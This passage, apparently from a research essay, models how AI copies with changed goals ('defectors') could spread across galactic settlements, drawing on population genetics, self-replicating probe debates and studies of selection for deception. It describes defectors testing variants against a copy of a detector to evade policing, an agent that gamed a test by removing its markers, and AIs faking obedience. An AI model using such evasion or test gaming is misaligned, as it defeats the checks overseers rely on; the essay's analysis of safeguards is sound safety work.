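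This delay helps only if errors are rare. With an error rate of one in a billion, each settlement produces its own defector every day and a successful line of defectors about every 50 days, so defectors appear everywhere without having to travel. If the rate were 10⁻¹⁸, the first successful line anywhere would start after about 137,000 years on average, and most other settlements would then have tens of thousands of years to prepare.

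Maruyama's result also requires balanced travel. *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* finds that when travel is frequent and unbalanced, a beneficial mutant that arises in a random place is less likely to take over. For neutral changes, where a change arises can determine whether it can take over at all, according to Blythe's *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift*. If all the settlements get their copies from one home system and send none back, a neutral change that arises in a colony can never take over the whole population. But one that takes over the home system will eventually reach every colony, so the home system would need the strictest checks.

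### When settlements die and others replace them

Suppose that each settlement dies once every 10,000 years on average, and a single copy from another settlement refounds it. An approximation from Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, gives the effective population size as

Ne ≈ D / (2(m + e)F)

Here m is the share of a settlement's copies that arrive from elsewhere each generation, and e is the chance per generation that the settlement dies. F measures how much more closely related copies in the same settlement are than copies in different settlements. It is close to 1 because each settlement has a single founder and so few copies travel. The effective population size, Ne, is then about 1.8 billion, or 1/550 of the actual population, and a neutral takeover takes only about 10 million years.

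The extinction of settlements makes it harder for defectors with an advantage to spread. A settlement of defectors that lasts 10,000 years sends out 100 travellers, two of which succeed, and refounds about one dead settlement. It therefore produces three new settlements, and the chance that defectors keep spreading beyond it is 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds. If settlements last only 1,000 years, it produces 1.2, and the chance falls to one-sixth. Barton shows that extinction never reduces the defectors' chance by more than half if founders come from many settlements. He also warns that this reduction differs from the reduction in Ne, so putting a smaller Ne into the usual formula would give the wrong answer. *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* finds that extinction makes harmful variants more likely to take over.

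I think the choice of founders is the larger danger for AI copies. When policing gives defectors a 10 percent disadvantage, one copy in 100 million is a defector. If a single random copy founds each settlement, one settlement in 100 million starts with a defector and no loyal copies to police it. With one settlement at each of a galaxy's 100 billion stars, that would be about 1,000 settlements. If each ship instead carried three copies from different lines, and two could overrule the third, the expected number of ships with a defecting majority would be about 3 × 10⁻⁵ across the whole galaxy.

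### Surfing at the frontier

When a population expands into new territory, the few individuals at the front become the ancestors of nearly everyone who later lives beyond it. A variant that happens to be at the front can therefore spread over a large area even if it has no advantage, which biologists call surfing.

In *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation* (2007), Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues mixed two strains of *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent label and let a droplet of the mixture grow into a colony. The colony started with about a million cells, according to the American Physical Society. In a well-mixed population of that size, drift would barely have changed the proportions of the two strains. But the colony's outer region separated into sectors of a single colour, because chance determined which cells in the thin band at its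 advancing edge left descendants.

*Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek and Nelson, 2008) reports similar sectors in yeast and models their boundaries as random walks. When two boundaries meet, the sector between them loses contact with the front and stops growing. On a straight front, the number of sectors halves each time the distance the front has travelled quadruples, until one is left. On a circular front, the growing circumference pulls the boundaries apart, so several sectors survive.

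A beneficial mutation produces a sector that keeps widening, at an angle proportional to the square root of its advantage. An advantage 100 times smaller therefore makes the sector only 10 times narrower, but would make a takeover 100 times slower in a well-mixed population. Harmful mutations can't hold a sector permanently, but they can ride the advancing front for a while and reach unusually high shares. Hallatschek and Nelson also find that the front can lose its original type at a much lower error rate than a well-mixed population would.

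*Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* (Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues, 2020) describes a longer experiment, which followed 10 lines of *E. coli* as they spread across plates for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations. The lines gained about three mutations a day, and by the end all 10 formed smaller colonies than at the start. Bacteria in well-mixed liquid, by contrast, usually become fitter over time. The experiment used mutators, strains with unusually high mutation rates, so the decline would probably be much slower in normal bacteria and slower still with accurate digital copying.

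These colonies were nearly flat, whereas a population spreading among nearby stars would at first expand in three dimensions. *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers* (García Vázquez, Mitarai and Jauffred, 2024) notes that there have been few experiments on three-dimensional growth. Over longer distances, the flat colony becomes a better comparison because the galaxy is roughly a disc.

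Surfing would matter most for the parts of a goal that nothing checks. The settlements descended from one ship could all share the same wrong answers, so a vote among them would not reveal the error. To find it, they would need to compare their answers with those of other regions or with the original file.

### How far away can help be?

Suppose defectors in one settlement double every year and the nearest help is 10 light years away. The alarm takes at least 10 years to arrive, and the response takes at least another 10. In those 20 years the defectors multiply by 2²⁰, or about a million.

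That assumes the response is a message, such as a new detection rule, which is useful only if loyal copies remain to apply it. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 110 years after the alarm went out, and by then the defectors would have run out of room to grow.

In the running example, defectors with a 1 percent daily advantage grow from one copy to half of a population of one billion in 5.7 years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) counts 52 stars within 15 light years of Earth but none within three, so sending a message to even the nearest star and getting a reply would take more than six years. Each settlement therefore has to do its own policing, with its own copy of the original file, machines for checking hashes and means of removing defectors.

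Distant settlements can still protect themselves from a ship carrying a changed goal, because a warning travels faster. Over 10 light years, the warning takes 10 years and a ship at a tenth of light speed takes 100, which gives the neighbours 90 years to prepare. But a changed goal that spreads through messages, such as the shared notes that can infect other copies, travels as fast as the warning, so a settlement that automatically installed updates from other stars would get no notice.

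The speed of light also limits how fast any variant can cross the galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide:

| How the variant spreads | Average speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Settled copies adopt it from messages | Speed of light | 100,000 years |
| Ships fly at a tenth of light speed and spend as long building new ships as they do flying | 5% of light speed | 2 million years |
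| One traveller a century leaves each settlement for another 5 light years away, and 2% succeed | About 0.1% of light speed | About 100 million years |

The first figure is a strict minimum, and the last is only a rough estimate. For comparison, Wiley cites estimates that self-copying probes would take 4 million to 300 million years to fill an empty galaxy. All of these times are far shorter than a trillion years.

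### The dispute over mutant probes

Astronomers have argued about defectors in space since the 1980s, because self-copying probes bear on why we see no aliens. In 1980 Frank Tipler argued that if other civilisations existed, their probes should already be here. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no wise civilisation would build such probes, since a mutant might destroy its makers or turn all the matter in the galaxy into copies of itself. By Ellery's account of their argument, about 150 generations would produce 10⁴⁷ probes.

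Tipler had already conceded that mutations were a danger, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design probes so that any mutant fails. Wiley, who defends this view, suggests that a simple checksum might be enough.

He also compares the roughly 10¹¹ replications needed to fill the galaxy with one probe per star to the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human body over a lifetime. Many people never get cancer despite all those divisions. He concludes that even without better engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

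Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, agree with Wiley that mutation wouldn't stop every civilisation from building probes, but they reject this comparison. A probe would have many parts that each correspond to a cell, as well as complex software, so copying a probe is more like copying a body. (Their own simulations don't test the risk, because they assume perfect copying. They also assume instant communication, which the authors admit is unrealistic.)

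The comparison also leaves out the error rate per copying. At an error rate of one in a billion, 10¹¹ replications would produce about 100 defectors. Wiley's figure holds only if a probe is no more likely than a cell to turn malignant per copying. It may be more likely, since most cancers need several changes in the same line of cells, while a probe might need only one.

It also leaves out any copying done after every star has a probe. A trillion copies that replace themselves daily would pass 10¹¹ copyings in less than three hours and 10¹⁶ in 27 years. Even a galaxy with one probe per star, each replaced every 1,000 years, would need 10²⁰ copyings over a trillion years. Wiley may still be right that exploration would be safe, but the reason would be that hashes catch nearly all damage to stored files, not that 10¹¹ is a small number.

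### Predators

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes would start to eat the others, which would slow or stop the exploration. Wiley answers that predators would have trouble catching prey that flies outward at top speed in every direction. A predator that arises east of the home star can't stop the probes going west before they reach the edge of the galaxy. At most, it could leave a "shadow" of unexplored space behind it. Only many predators could surround the whole expansion.

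This is a good reply about explorers, but it doesn't help a population that settles down. Nicholson and Forgan note that probes that stay in explored regions are vulnerable to attack. Copies that stay behind to preserve a goal would be too.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, model what happens when the two kinds meet. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are

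dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy + (A − γ)y + Bx

The originals multiply at rate α, lose βxy to predators, and mutate into predators at rate B. Predators gain δxy from eating originals, die at rate γ, and multiply at rate A by using the same raw materials as the originals.

Earlier models left out A, so predators could multiply only by eating prey. The two populations then tend to rise and fall in cycles, which is what Ellery expects of predatory probes. But if A is greater than γ, predators multiply even without prey. The originals start to decline once the number of predators, y, passes (α − B)/β, and because the predators keep multiplying, the originals die out and the galaxy fills with mutants.

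The model has no policing and no limit on raw materials, so it describes what happens after local defences have failed. Chen and colleagues advise against a "kill" code that stops a probe from gathering materials once it no longer recognises the originals as its own kind. Linking gathering to recognition could let one mutation affect both and produce predators that eat only originals, which would end the exponential growth. This advice suits builders who want as many probes as possible, whatever the probes do. Builders who want to preserve a goal have the opposite priority, although they should still avoid designs in which a single fault breaks two safeguards.

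Ellery proposes a limit on the number of generations, modelled on the Hayflick limit, the number of times a normal human cell can divide. It would stop mutants whose counters still worked, but a copying error can break the counter, just as it can break the stop rule in Bostrom's nanobots. Crossing the galaxy in hops of five light years takes 20,000 generations, so the limit would have to be at least that high, but a mutant that doubled each generation could produce 100 billion descendants in 37.

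### Selection for speed

Robin Hanson argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that selection would eventually determine how colonists at an interstellar frontier behave, whatever they originally preferred. The lineages that reach empty systems first leave the most descendants there. The frontier therefore fills with colonists that travel fast and use local resources to launch more ships.

Wiley's work on a model by Geoffrey Landis supports part of this. In the original model, each new colony has a one in three chance of being able to expand, and expansion eventually stops when colonies that don't expand surround the rest. Wiley gave every colony a 1 percent chance per step of switching between expanding and not expanding. Expansion then started again, and he concludes that any chance above zero would let it reach every site. A policy of restraint therefore has to hold in every colony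 along the edge, because a single colony that loses it can settle everything beyond.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum have proposed that fast-growing civilisations collapse and slow-growing ones survive. Wiley objects that on Earth the fast expanders won. The history of one planet is weak evidence for either view, and both could be right if the frontier keeps moving while the regions behind it collapse.

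Frontier selection could also work against error checking. Suppose ships fly for 100 years between stars 10 light years apart and then spend 100 years building the next ships. If checking the new copies takes 1 percent of the building time, a line that skips the checks saves one year in 200 and advances 0.5 percent faster. After 4,000 light years it would be 20 light years ahead, and it would reach each new star in its path first. Builders could remove this advantage by checking the copies during the flight, which adds no delay, and carrying spare files to repair any that fail.

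## Do the models hold when new versions are designed or learned?

A settlement that checks every file perfectly can still end up with a different goal, because AI systems also change by learning and redesign. The models so far mostly treat goal changes as rare accidents that happen to one copy at a time. Boudry and fellow philosopher Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that AI doesn't fit this picture well. In the clearest cases of natural selection, a population changes by small random steps, but engineers, or AI systems that improve themselves, can replace a whole design with one they expect to work better.

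Such a change can spread only if it outlasts the task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that end with the task, changes that carry over into later work, and changes that alter how the system generates and approves future changes. Successors can inherit a lasting change through memories, weights or a new master file.

### Learning can change a goal without any error

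As Forethought points out, error correction does not protect against changes that come from running programs correctly. An AI that acts in the world has to adjust its habits, and its goal may consist partly of those habits. The meaning of the concepts in a goal can also change. For example, an AI whose goal is to protect citizens might have to decide whether a digital copy of a person is a citizen.

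Suppose learning turns one copy in a million into a defector each day, 1,000 times the error rate in the running example. A trillion copies would then gain a million defectors a day. Resetting every copy and its memory once a month would keep the number of defectors below about 30 million, as long as they had no copying advantage.

Resets also erase useful knowledge, so Forethought suggests combining them with supervision. A researcher could keep learning for years while copies that learn much less approve each of its ideas. Such supervisors could look for several signs of drift:

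- the researcher's wishes plainly contradict the original goal;
- a less-informed copy objects when it hears a fair summary of the researcher's plans;
- copies reach different judgments when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

Majority votes among copies help only if the copies drift independently. If one argument persuades every copy that reads it, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy. Presenting the evidence to each copy differently can expose some of these shared failures.

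Testing could also miss a defector that misbehaves only when it sees an input that testers can't produce but it can recognise, such as the prime factors of a very large number. Forethought suggests supervising systems whenever such an input appears, and using tools that show what the systems are computing.

### One redesign can replace every copy

A changed goal introduced by a redesign doesn't have to spread from copy to copy. Suppose, again for illustration, that the operators replace the master file once a year, and each new design has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a changed goal that nobody notices. The goal would then change about once every 1,000 years. Each time, every copy would have the new goal within a day, even if that goal gave no copying advantage, and no loyal copies would remain to police the others.

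Neither the number of copies nor the selection coefficient affects this result. Over a trillion years, the operators would make about a billion unnoticed changes. To expect fewer than one, they would have to either eventually stop redesigning or reduce the chance of such a change per redesign to below one in a trillion, which they could never confirm by testing.

One advantage of redesign is that operators can study a single new design for as long as they like before releasing it. But the new version may be more capable than its testers. Forethought proposes improving in small steps and having many testers, with more combined computing power, examine each new version.

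### Harris's tree of designs

Harris presents a mathematical model of AI systems that design their own successors, in which evolution moves along a branching tree of programs. Each program's code determines the probabilities of the designs it proposes, and its fitness is the amount of computing that humans decide to give its successors. The tree never leads back to an earlier program, whereas a second mutation in DNA can reverse the first.

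A design's fitness today is a poor guide to its long-term success, because its successors may be very different. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent

g = lim Z(t)^(1/t) as t → ∞

where Z(t) is the number of descendants that one program would have after t generations if nothing limited the population's size. The exponent is the lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run, using the geometric mean.

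Suppose design A doubles in its first generation, but its descendants multiply by only 1.1 each generation. Design B only replaces itself at first, but its descendants multiply by 1.5. A's line is larger for three generations, then B's overtakes it in the fourth. After 50 generations, B's descendants outnumber A's by about two million to one.

This changes how we should use the sign of s. In the earlier models, defectors with a lasting disadvantage shrink. Harris instead compares long-run growth rates, and he proves that a group of designs takes over if its rate stays above that of all the others. A defector that copies itself slowly could therefore win by designing better successors. In a finite population, it would first have to survive long enough to do so. Harris's equations leave out this risk because they track expected numbers, so no line is ever lost by chance.

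Fitness need not rise in this model. In the simplest case, every program designs exactly one kind of successor, so all the programs running at any time are identical. The covariance in Price's equation is then zero, and selection has no effect. If each design is worse than the last, fitness can fall towards zero.

Harris finds that a condition he calls η-locking prevents this decline. Under this condition, every program must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself that makes only exact copies from then on. If the fitness that designs can reach has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches that limit.

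The reason is that unlocked programs keep losing successors to locked lines. If η is 1 percent and copies of the best reachable design double each generation, the unlocked programs can multiply by at most 1.98 each generation. Locked copies of the best design multiply by 2, so their ratio to the unlocked programs at least doubles every 69 generations. Without an upper limit on fitness, new designs can keep outgrowing all the locked ones, and a large share of the population may have low fitness at any time.

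Locking resembles copying from a hashed file, but it preserves many designs without favouring the original goal. The design that multiplies fastest then prevails through selection, and if it is a defector, locking makes its success permanent.

### Selection for passing the test

Harris also considers what happens if humans allocate computing partly on the basis of a false impression. He splits fitness into two parts that add up:

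f = capability + deception

He assumes that programs inherit and redesign the two parts independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts approach their highest reachable values. For example, if capability contributes up to 1.5 to fitness and deception up to 0.3, the most capable honest design multiplies by 1.5 per generation, and an equally capable design with maximum deception multiplies by 1.8. If the two designs start in equal numbers, the deceptive one would be ten times as common after 13 generations.

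This result depends on deception gaining programs more successors overall. If deceptive programs lose more successors to policing than they gain by deceiving, the same theorem implies selection for honesty. Harris suggests allocating computing by objective performance on a task instead of human judgment. Programs might still cheat on the task, but there would be less selection for deceiving people.

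His model leaves out communication, alliances and merged code, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to each other or to humans. A defector that studied its evaluators and planned how to get past them would therefore be harder to control than the model implies.

Jonathan Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* makes a similar point with simulated populations. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which may be negative, and a separate effect on test scores. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting.

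When beliefs' true values were unrelated to their effects on the test, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from 25 percent to about 35 percent. When the two matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive. Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10 percent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32 percent of those in the final population were deceptive. The actual increase was somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the neutral cluster also contained some deceptive beliefs. When 50 percent came from the deceptive cluster, 55 percent were deceptive at the end.

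Mutation replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, which gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly negative.

Better testing helped only in some forms:

| Change to the simulation | Average true value | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators gradually get better at judging true value | Up 0.048 (borderline) | Down 0.101 |
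| Tests adapt to target common deceptive beliefs | Down 0.060 | No clear change |
| Both of these, plus mutation | Up 0.122 | No clear change |

The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points when only the evaluators improved, and by 8.7 points with the full combination. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it isn't clear whether the full combination is necessary. In the simulation, beliefs also act separately, and models can't recognise a test and change their answers. The results are good evidence that selection can spread deception without anyone planning it, but we can learn little about real AI systems from the percentages.

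### Faster search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao compare how quickly populations adapt by selection, by inherited learning and by deliberate search. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions produces offspring. Since everyone faces the same conditions, a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches the probability that that action succeeds.

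In their main example, one action's chance of success rises from 40 to 60 percent, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. With inherited learning, the others close 10 percent of the gap each generation. With search, they first generate one or more variants and keep the best. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

| How the population adapts | Generations to recover 99 percent of the lost growth |
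|---|---|
| Selection among fixed behaviours | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus ten trial variants per generation | 3.9 |

Learning improves the common type directly, without a rare type first having to multiply, so the waiting times in earlier sections could be large overestimates for changes that copies learn or design.

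Search follows whatever target the evaluator uses, which is dangerous if that target is wrong. Lo and Zhao prove that the searching lineage approaches a wrong target at the same rate as it would approach the right one. More variants only make the lineage reach the wrong target sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system whose AI agents modify their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

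Natural selection eventually corrects the error in their model, because individuals with the best behaviour have more offspring, but this can take a long time. Suppose the evaluator's target is 58 percent when the right figure is 60. The searching lineage gets very close to 58 percent in about six generations, and the correct type's advantage over it is then only 0.08 percent per generation. If the correct type starts at one in 10,000, it would need about 11,000 generations to reach half the population.

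Even this slow correction may not help founders who want to preserve a goal. In the model, the best behaviour is by definition the one that multiplies fastest, so if that is defection, selection moves the population further from the founders' goal. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation and assume that every trial variant moves towards the target, so real searches would probably be slower and less reliable.

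### Does selection by humans favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape AI more than its designers' intentions do. An AI that breaks the law when it won't get caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may do better, and other companies will copy it. He predicts that companies will also drop human checks that slow them down, and that once AIs design their own successors, humans will lose control over the next generation's goals. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he expects the most influential AIs to be selfish.

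Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made most dogs friendlier than wolves. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as humans choose which AIs to copy, selection favours whatever traits humans want, which could be obedience or, for a military, lethality. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports this view and predicts that AI selected for usefulness will flatter its users rather than dominate them.

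In a blog post also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that fierce competition can make products safer. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer because passengers demand safety. This comparison works only for failures that customers can see, such as crashes. An AI that deceives its evaluators well looks like a good product.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might fake obedience to avoid removal. They reply that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so faking obedience can't explain where selfishness comes from. Natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers responding.

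This is a good reply to the claim that selection by humans will create scheming AIs from nothing. It is a weaker reply to the claim that selection can spread deception that already exists. The beliefs in Eicher's simulations have no motives, yet deceptive ones can spread because they improve test scores. Deception could first arise from a copying error or a bad lesson. Even flattery would count as defection if the founders' goal required honesty and successors inherited the habit.

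Both sides agree that AIs competing and reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario and contrast it with a "breeder" scenario, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction. The three researchers want that control to be central and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether competition will lead humans to give up that control.

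Selection wouldn't necessarily become blind if humans lost control, though, because Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent AIs could direct their own evolution. Loyal copies could therefore take over from the human operators in choosing which versions to copy, provided they could still recognise the original goal.

### Policing defectors that redesign themselves

The policing threshold still applies to defectors that arise by learning or redesign. The threshold is a/(1 + a), where a is the defectors' growth advantage without policing. The formula is based on the number of successors, so it doesn't matter how the first defector arose.

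However, a defector that designs its successors can change both a and the chance of getting caught. Suppose one variant in 1,000 evades the checks. If defectors arise by random errors, 999 out of 1,000 remain detectable. But a defector that could privately test 1,000 variants against a copy of the detector would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that evades it. Policing that was three times as strong as necessary could then fail against that defector's descendants.

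Separate safeguards lose much of their value for the same reason. With two safeguards, the average wait for a takeover was about 27,000 years because two unrelated accidents had to happen in the same lineage. A defector that understood both safeguards could remove them in a single generation by designing a successor without them.

Operators could still prevent such a successor from running by having every machine accept only files whose hashes are on an approved list. However evasive its design, the successor could not run until someone added its hash to the list. The machines that maintain the list would need the strongest protection, and they should not accept new designs on the recommendation of the copies that produced them.
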